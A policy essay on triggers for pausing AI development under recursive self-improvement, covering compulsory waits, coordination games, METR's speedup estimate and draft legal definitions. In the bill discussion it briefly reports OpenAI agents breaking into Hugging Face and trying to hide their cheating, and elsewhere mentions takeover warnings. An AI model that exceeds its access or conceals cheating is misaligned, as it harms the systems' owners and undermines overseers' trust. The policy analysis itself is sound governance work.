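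Amodei starts from the difficulty of saying when self-improvement begins. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, and he does not want to ban that. At the other extreme, AI systems would build their successors without human involvement or understanding, which he considers dangerous for any company to attempt. A compulsory wait, which he compares to a control rod in a reactor, limits how fast AI can improve itself wherever a company falls between these extremes.

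The wait would set a legal minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. With a 60-day wait, no more than about six successive models could feed back into research in a year, though each could still be a large improvement on the last.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own. During that time, it will not use a new frontier model for research to make future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that safety and security work can still use the model and that Amodei describes such steps as experiments. Anthropic also delayed initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest.

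In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress takes place during the waits. Six waits would then gain 84 days. He suspects that six generations is too many, which would make the gain even smaller. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same.

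Häggström's assumption that research stops during the wait is generous to Anthropic. In practice, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) account for this continued research and find modest delays. Both are based on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

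| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The estimates assume the wait applies throughout the acceleration, and Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume it covers every small improvement from January 2027. Even with these assumptions, the estimates fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Postponing a single training run gains even less time. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement gains two or three days because the research behind the run continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

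A wait doesn't remove the need for definitions either. Someone has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a developer could avoid the rule by making many improvements that are each too small to count as significant. The wording might also miss a model that is no more capable than the last but costs a tenth as much to run. Such a model would let the same chips do ten times as much AI research, and in Tadepalli's simulations this kind of efficiency was usually the limiting factor in the loop.

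A stricter form of the rule would require developers to do their research with models that are at least some months old. An inspector would then need only the date of each model. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo compare this "deployment lag" with a "freeze", which bars models above a chosen level of ability from AI research. A freeze would again require testing whether models had reached a given level. They also consider a cap on the share of computing power that goes to making AI more capable, which they judge about as good as a lag or slightly better. They would prefer to combine the cap and the lag, since a cap slows research at once and a lag matters more over time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate very roughly that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Auditors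 would have to verify how each company used its chips, but nobody would have to establish that progress had accelerated.

Standing limits like these are a burden even in years when there is no danger, so it is hard to make them strict enough to matter. A trigger's main advantage is that it avoids this constant burden. A wait could also make a trigger work better by giving evaluators time with each model before researchers start using it. Fourteen days is about as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1, while 60 to 90 days would fit an investigation as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. Evaluators could test the model's capabilities during the wait, but they could see its effect on the pace of research only after researchers began using it.

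## Would anyone agree that the trigger had been met?

Even a trigger that fires early enough is useless if the people who have to stop don't accept that it has fired. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) would convince everyone until AGI already existed. AGI usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

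### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. According to a textbook hosted by CNM, a college in New Mexico, they asked participants to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. A few minutes later they released white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
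|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but the observed rate of 38% is far lower.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. Each person acts calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people acting calm. A fire alarm gets people out because they all hear it and know that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The alarm doesn't have to be good evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire, and he considers smoke under a door a stronger sign.

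Embarrassment may not be the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard what sounded like a seizure in another room were less likely to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though nobody could see what they did. Groups don't always freeze, though. doc.surf's *Bystander effect* describes a 2019 study by Philpot and colleagues of more than 200 surveillance recordings of public conflicts. At least one bystander stepped in more than 90% of the time, and help was more likely when more people were present. But a street fight is much easier to recognise than a hidden fire, and the signs of an intelligence explosion are ambiguous, more like the smoke.

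### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky argues that people can explain away any AI achievement this way. Even the people closest to a technology can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew two years later.

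Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. He concluded that experts who call AGI distant mostly don't rely on any model of future progress. He also predicted that if anyone proposed an alarm for AGI, the next person would propose a completely different one.

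But an alarm may still be possible even if the evidence is arguable. Yudkowsky himself says that a fire alarm gets people out of a building even though it is poor evidence of fire.

Katja Grace (2021), who has run large surveys of AI experts, makes a similar point in her reply, *Beyond Fire Alarms*. She observes that fire alarms are man-made. People choose how much smoke will set one off and give someone the authority to clear the building. She recommends doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks before anyone has a reason to dispute them and getting recognised authorities to endorse both the benchmarks and the response.

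Grace also doubts that real alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a smoke alarm was ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a fire warden's vest told them to. She thinks alarms work less by creating common knowledge than by giving people outside evidence to point to and an authority to obey. A university official who wrote the evacuation rule months ago is not embarrassed when the alarm rings, and the students can leave without admitting they are afraid because the rule requires it.

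She also disagrees that people stay paralysed until an alarm goes off. Usually someone mentions the smell of smoke, someone else goes to look, and each person who leaves makes it easier for the next to leave. Concern about the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering spread in roughly this way, without one decisive event.

This reply does not refute Yudkowsky's claim that the evidence will stay arguable, and METR's 1.9 is a good example of such evidence. But his claim that there can be no alarm does not hold as a general rule, because a pause trigger is an attempt to build one. Gradual concern is also less reassuring for AI than for the ozone layer, because if AI progress is accelerating, people may not have time to persuade each other one at a time.

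### Stopping only if the other stops

Embarrassment matters less to AI developers than losing to a rival. Suppose two developers, A and B, face a real danger and value the outcomes as follows:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 0 |
| **A continues** | A gets 0, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by doing what it expects B to do, whether that is pausing or continuing. A should pause only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that B will, since at 60% the expected gain from pausing (0.6 × 2) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 3).

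These numbers are based on the assumption that each developer prefers pausing together to racing ahead alone. If continuing while the other paused were worth 4, each would continue whatever it expected the other to do. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described the laboratories' position. A better alarm would not solve it, and getting the developers to pause would require penalties for continuing.

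Where two developers do want to stop together, it isn't enough for both to know about the danger. Developer A may doubt that developer B knows, or that B knows that A knows. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that such doubts can prevent two parties from coordinating.

In one version of his game, there is a one-in-ten chance of danger, which only A can detect. Pausing when there is no danger always has a payoff of -3. If A detects danger, its computer automatically sends B a warning. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

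- If B receives nothing, there is almost certainly no danger, so B continues.
- If A sends a warning and gets no confirmation, either the warning or the confirmation got lost. A lost warning is slightly more likely, because B can only confirm a warning that arrives. The chance that B knows about the danger is therefore just under 50%. A needs 60%, so it continues, even though it knows that the danger is real.
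- If B confirms the warning and hears nothing more, either its confirmation or A's reply got lost. A lost confirmation is slightly more likely, and in that case A continues, as just explained. So B continues too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. The exchange lasts about a hundred messages on average. By then both developers know about the danger, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels. They still don't pause, because common knowledge requires every level and the last message sent may not have arrived.

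Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, and real executives would probably trust each other after a few confirmations. The result also depends on the size of the loss from pausing alone. If that loss were 1 instead of 3, A would need only a 33% chance that B would pause, and both could stop after a single successful warning. But when the loss is very large, a developer that is certain of the danger may still continue because it is unsure what its rival believes.

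A public announcement removes the problem of the last message. If both developers watch an inspectorate announce its finding at the same press conference, neither has to wonder whether the other has heard. Both might still continue, because continuing remains the best response to a rival that continues. An agreement made beforehand gives each a reason to expect the other to stop.

### A crude line or an accurate estimate

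Doubts about a rival can also prevent a pause even when measurements are very accurate. Suppose A and B agree to pause when the pace of AI progress reaches twice the baseline, but each measures it privately. A's reading is 2. If the two developers' errors are independent and A knows nothing else about the pace, there is a 50% chance that B's reading is at least 2. A needs 60% confidence that B will pause, so it waits for a higher reading, such as 2.2. But B has the same reason to wait, and when A's reading is 2.2, the chance that B's is at least as high is again 50%. The same is true of any higher reading, so none is high enough for A to pause. More accurate instruments would not help, because the chance would still be 50%.

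With a single public reading, neither developer has to guess what the other sees. Suppose the true pace is 2.2, and the public reading has a standard deviation of 0.6, twice that of each private one. The public reading will be above 2 about 63% of the time, and both developers will see it. Even if each developer stopped whenever its own private reading was above 2, both would stop only 56% of the time, and just one would stop 38% of the time.

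The crude line causes more false alarms. At a harmless pace of 1.5, the public reading would exceed 2 about 20% of the time, while two private readings would almost never both exceed it. Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm a pause would do.

### What researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which resembles the argument for a crude public line.

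The researchers were divided on whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. One forecaster argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the risk people are worried about. For example, a test score is easy to check but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry but is hard to test. Others thought verification would be extremely difficult, or that a line set early would look silly later. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

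The 25 interviewees agreed more about the danger than about how to respond. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. However, 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. University researchers were more sceptical than those at frontier companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research.

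Part of this divide is social, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. One doctoral student said academics who raise such scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while staff at frontier companies said their leaders encourage these discussions. So embarrassment may explain some of the silence in universities, but not why companies keep going.

The sample was small and not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. One author devised the categories alone. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before Anthropic's progress sped up, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

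### After METR's report

On 5 November 2026, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and AP reported it the same day. Anyone following AI could read the figure and know that others had too. Publishing the estimate was therefore a partial test of whether a public number close to a threshold that a company had named in advance would produce agreement.

Many people who already took self-improvement seriously became more worried. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, and Mowshowitz also lists the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano among them. Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lorica thought the finding was significant despite its limitations, but said it made the question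 of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement more urgent.

Mowshowitz asked why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress. One possible answer, from Yudkowsky, is that a report from a recognised evaluator makes it respectable to act on evidence people already had. But METR's number was also news to some specialists, including the AI Futures Project's forecasters.

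*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is sceptical of the benchmarks because they test problems with checkable answers, which companies now train their models to solve. It also notes that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. It cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions taken from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did very badly at the rest, often persisting with approaches that had plainly failed. This is good evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone, but it doesn't contradict METR, because AI can double the pace of research while people choose the direction.

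Nobody with the power to stop Anthropic's research treated the figure as a signal to do so. By early December, Anthropic had not announced a decision about its threshold, and no government had ordered a halt. Within a month of the report, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a compulsory wait between models and OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, but neither proposal used the twofold threshold. Yudkowsky had predicted that each person who proposed an alarm would choose a different one.

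People therefore still argued about the named threshold, but more precisely than a vague promise would have allowed. They could dispute whether 1.9 was close enough to 2, which baseline to use and how much of the speedup came from AI. But the case was a poor test of whether a public threshold can coordinate a pause, because Anthropic's wording was public while much of the evidence and the final decision were not. The threshold also applied only to Anthropic, so its rivals would have had no commitment to stop even if everyone had agreed that it had been crossed.

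## How could a law define the trigger?

Unlike Anthropic's policy, a law could bind every developer and let an agency or a court decide whether the trigger had been met. It would also need much more precise wording, because a developer facing an expensive halt would challenge the definition, and under some bills the people responsible for a violation could go to prison.

### What a definition has to do

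A legal definition must give fair notice, which means that people can tell beforehand whether the law covers what they plan to do. In the late 1990s, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and only required drivers to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and prudent". After a driver challenged a ticket for doing 85 miles an hour, the state's supreme court struck the rule down in 1998 because neither drivers nor police could know what speed it allowed. Montana then set a limit of 75. A ban on "dangerously fast" AI progress would likewise leave developers and regulators unable to know what pace it allowed.

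Vague predictions of harm can fail for a similar reason. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, guess how risky it was, and guess how much risk was enough.

The agency must also be able to prove, with evidence it can get, that the definition applies. Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would extend a legal definition to AI that "may possess" one or more "indicator properties" of self-awareness. Scientists have no agreed test for self-awareness, and "may" makes it almost impossible for a developer to show that its system falls outside the definition. An agency can far more easily prove how many chips a company bought.

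A definition that is clear and provable can still cover too much or too little. A chess program that learns by playing against itself is improving itself, but a law meant to stop an intelligence explosion shouldn't cover it. A ban on any model that "retrains itself" would miss two models that retrain each other. The definition must also still work when the technology changes. If a law applied only to "large language models", developers could avoid it by switching to another design.

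### Rules, standards and combinations

A rule, such as a limit of 75 miles an hour, sets an exact threshold in advance. A standard, such as "reasonable and prudent", states the aim and leaves someone to apply it to each case. Rules make it clearer in advance what is prohibited, and violations are easier to prove. But a 75 mph limit prohibits a careful driver from doing 80 on an empty road and allows a reckless one to do 70 in fog. In AI law, "10^26 operations" is a rule and "greatly accelerates research" is a standard.

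Drafters can combine the two by adding a technical annex, a detailed list that governments can change without rewriting the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons mainly by their purpose, while its annex lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor. In November 2019, governments agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to the annex, twenty months after attackers had used one in England. That was quick for a treaty, but AI developers working at twice their previous pace would make more than three years' progress in that time.

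The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that relies more heavily on rules. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Because better algorithms would allow more capable AI to be trained within those limits, the draft also restricts research into them. That restriction is much harder to define than the limits, since a faster way to multiply matrices might help with both weather forecasting and AI training.

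A legislature can also let an agency change the threshold later. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition by rule, but Congress would have to approve it. That keeps an official from changing the law alone, but it makes updates slower. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10^26, so Congress would already have had to approve a new definition to cover them.

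If the US Congress wants an agency to define the trigger, it should say so in the law. The Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If Congress banned "recursive self-improvement" without saying who should define it, a court could replace the agency's definition with its own. That would be less likely if Congress told the agency to define the term within stated limits.

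The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress in late 2026, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Delegation would be particularly important for a rate-based trigger, because a legislature is badly placed to choose an index of AI ability that will still work in three years. The legislature could, however, require the agency to publish its index, baseline and threshold before the measurements begin.

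Another technique is the rebuttable presumption, which treats something as true unless the other side disproves it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations works this way. Presumptions are useful when the developer holds most of the evidence, but the law must also specify how strong the disproof has to be. For example, METR's main estimate left about a 40% chance that Anthropic's pace had more than doubled. If a law presumed such a doubling and Anthropic only had to show that it was more likely false than true, the roughly 60% chance that it hadn't happened would be enough. That would fall short of "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter American standard that many judges put at around 75%.

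### Defining superintelligence

The most ambitious American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The definition in Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill they introduced three weeks later was narrower. It covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

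The change matters because "match" would cover AGI, and a trigger at that level might apply to systems that already exist. But "human performance" could still mean that of an average adult, a specialist in each field, or the best person alive. Today's models beat an average adult at most written examinations, and most specialists at some. Whether a system meets a threshold of "most domains", or of a percentage of research tasks, also depends on how finely someone divides the domains or tasks.

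The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This describes the danger directly, but no agency could safely test for that ability. An inspector would have to infer it from smaller tests, and the definition doesn't specify which results would be enough.

Other bills try to cover systems before they become dangerous by using words such as "potential". A defence bill on Congress.wiki defines artificial general intelligence as systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence" across most cognitive tasks. Under S. 2938, as described in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a system counts as a superintelligence only if it works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could potentially modify itself to get around human control. Requiring all three narrows the definition, but "potentially" widens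 it again, because almost any system that can write code could potentially modify itself.

The word "superintelligence" is too ambiguous to define a trigger by itself. President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A week later, an executive order made "Super Intelligence" the administration's name for all AI. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, but if a law now banned "superintelligence" without defining it, people could dispute whether the ban covered ordinary AI such as spam filters.

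### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence alone would come too late to stop the process that produces it, so the Sanders–Casar bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. One is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call mentions others, including the capacity to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, whether inside a company or outside it.

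Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories have already built. The bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once, without defining it, and relies on the traits instead. The sponsors' own press release said today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concedes that whether METR's doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

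A court could read the bill more narrowly. To "automate the process" might mean automating all of it, and people at OpenAI still choose the research priorities. The bill's structure supports this reading. The bill separately pauses "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and would later let companies build such systems under a charter from the new department. If the precursor traits already banned every frontier model for good, few models would be left to charter, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a law pointless.

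That argument doesn't help with the other traits. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to hide their cheating, which sounds very much like a capacity to deceive humans. Since one trait is enough, the bill would still cover those agents even if the research trait were read narrowly. Reason's charge therefore seems right about the wording, even if the sponsors intended something narrower. The bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, with up to 20 years in prison in some cases, so a developer could not safely rely on a court choosing the narrower reading.

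The research trait is also flawed because it treats acceleration as a property of the AI system, when acceleration also depends on the laboratory using it. A company with plenty of spare chips might double its pace of research with a model that made almost no difference at a company short of them. An inspector therefore could not tell from the model alone whether it "greatly" accelerated research.

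Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is a weak criticism of the definition, because a pause trigger has to act before the harm. Laws already forbid people to keep explosives without a licence because of what explosives could do. The definition is too broad because "could lead to", much like the risk test in *Johnson*, sets no limit on how likely or how direct the path must be. Faster chips or even a mathematics course could lead to superintelligence.

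One strength of the bill is that it covers internal use. By contrast, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval only before a developer releases an advanced model, and by then the developer's researchers may have been using it for months.

### Where routine development ends

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, finds no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to find thresholds that governments and developers could act on. The institute describes recursive self-improvement as a system improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become "meaningfully more capable", then using the improved version to make further improvements.

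The last part of that description excludes a lot of routine work. If AI improves the accuracy of a program that only translates, the improvement does not feed back into AI research. But a laboratory that uses one Claude model to help build the next, and then uses the next for the same purpose, arguably meets the description even if people make every decision. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because the same model can be a coding assistant in one arrangement and an unsupervised researcher in another.

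The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also focuses on how the work is arranged. He distinguishes delegating a task to AI from automating the task, automating a whole process, speeding up progress and recursive self-improvement. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, so they would remain a bottleneck even if every task were automated. A closed loop would remove that bottleneck. Narayanan calls the loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing power, superintelligence or harm. An inspector can look for the points where people intervene, which makes the loop more tractable in one respect, but someone still has to decide which interventions count.

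A Chinese proposal replaces the single line with five tiers. *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"), a July 2026 essay in the Economic Observer, criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for regulating models' abilities without breaking the loop into parts.

| Tier | What the AI does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolate the system and keep logs |
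| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Limit its resources and permissions, and submit it to outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | Get a special licence and undergo continuous audits |
| 5 | Complete recursive self-improvement | Never develop it unsupervised; get the highest security and an international evaluation for every experiment |

The essay defines the top tier by five steps: the system finds its own weaknesses, proposes new methods, builds a new version, judges independently whether that version is better and safe, and passes the work on to it with less human help each time. The essay classes systems that do only part of this as "weak" or partial recursive self-improvement. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve finds better algorithms, but people supply the function that scores them. Meta's HyperAgents rewrites the program that runs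 its agents but doesn't retrain the underlying model.

Tiers let a regulator respond mildly to weak evidence, but they also create four boundaries to argue about instead of one. "Most of the research process" in tier 4 could mean most of the code, the hours or the decisions. The essay also requires people to approve every major change at every tier, so a developer can argue that its system still depends on people and belongs in tier 4 rather than the top tier, even if that approval is only a formality.

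All these definitions assume that someone can identify the system that is improving. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and notes that where people draw a system's boundary affects what they think it can do. A model that trains a successor doesn't change its own weights, so a ban on systems that "modify their own functions" might miss it. The same ban might cover an assistant that saves a note about a user's preferences, because the note changes how it behaves next time. A drafter can avoid the problem by regulating who makes the decisions in developing the next model, whichever systems are involved.

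### One clause and four cases

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI development only when people no longer direct it, and starts with this clause:

> A developer shall stop training new models for ninety days if it uses an AI system that improves AI systems, including itself, without human involvement.

Automated tuning meets this condition. For many years, laboratories have used software that tries hundreds of training settings, such as how strongly a model adjusts to each example, and keeps the combination with the best score. No person takes part while it runs, so if the software counts as an AI system, the clause would halt work over this technique.

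A coding assistant does not meet it, since a programmer asks for each change and decides whether to keep it. It is unclear whether agents that run experiments chosen by people do. People are involved at the start, but the agents may then work for days without them, and the clause does not specify when people must be involved.

In the last case, an AI system plans the research, runs it, trains its own successor and sends a two-page summary to an employee, who signs it. Because the signature counts as human involvement, the clause would allow this case, the only one the legislature wanted to prevent, but would stop the tuning software.

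A redraft could replace "human involvement" with particular decisions:

> 1. A developer shall stop training new models for ninety days if AI systems, separately or together, do all of the following in developing a model that will help develop later models: (a) choose what to investigate; (b) choose how to judge the results; and (c) choose which changes the model will include.
>
> 2. A person makes one of these choices only if that person has the time, information and authority to choose differently.
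>
> 3. If the developer's records do not show that a person made a choice, the agency shall presume that an AI system made it, unless the developer proves otherwise.
>
> 4. The agency shall publish examples of each kind of choice and revise them at least every six months.

| Case | Legislature's aim | First clause | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tuning of training settings | Continue | Stop | Continue |
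| Coding assistant | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Agents run experiments chosen by people | Continue | Unclear | Continue |
| AI trains its successor and a person signs off | Stop | Continue | Stop |

The tuning software decides only which settings to use, because people choose what it may vary and how to score the results. In the third case, people still choose what to investigate. In the last case, AI counts as making all three choices unless the employee could realistically have chosen differently. Dividing the work between several models would not help the developer, because the redraft counts them together. The presumption gives the developer a reason to keep good records. The published examples work like an annex.

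The weakest phrase in the redraft is "choose what to investigate". An employee who tells the agents to "make the next model better at coding" has chosen something, but the agents may make every important choice. Some real work is already hard to classify for this reason. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The agency would have to use its examples to show how specific an instruction must be to count as choosing, perhaps by requiring a person to choose each line of research that uses more than a stated amount of computing power.

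Replacing "all of the following" with "any of the following" would make it harder for a laboratory to avoid the trigger by keeping one token human choice, but the tuning software would again cause a halt. Requiring any two of the three would avoid that halt, but it would also stop a laboratory where staff chose the experiments and agents judged the results and decided what went into the model. Better wording can't settle whether the law should stop that laboratory, because that depends on the law's aim.

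Paragraph 2 is a standard, and a developer could not always be sure that its reviewers had enough time and information. That would be a serious flaw if crossing the line were itself a crime. The legislature could instead have the agency order a halt when it finds that the condition has been met, and make it a crime only to disobey the order. The developer would then know exactly what it had to stop and when. The order would have to stay in force during any appeal, because the appeal could easily last longer than the ninety days.
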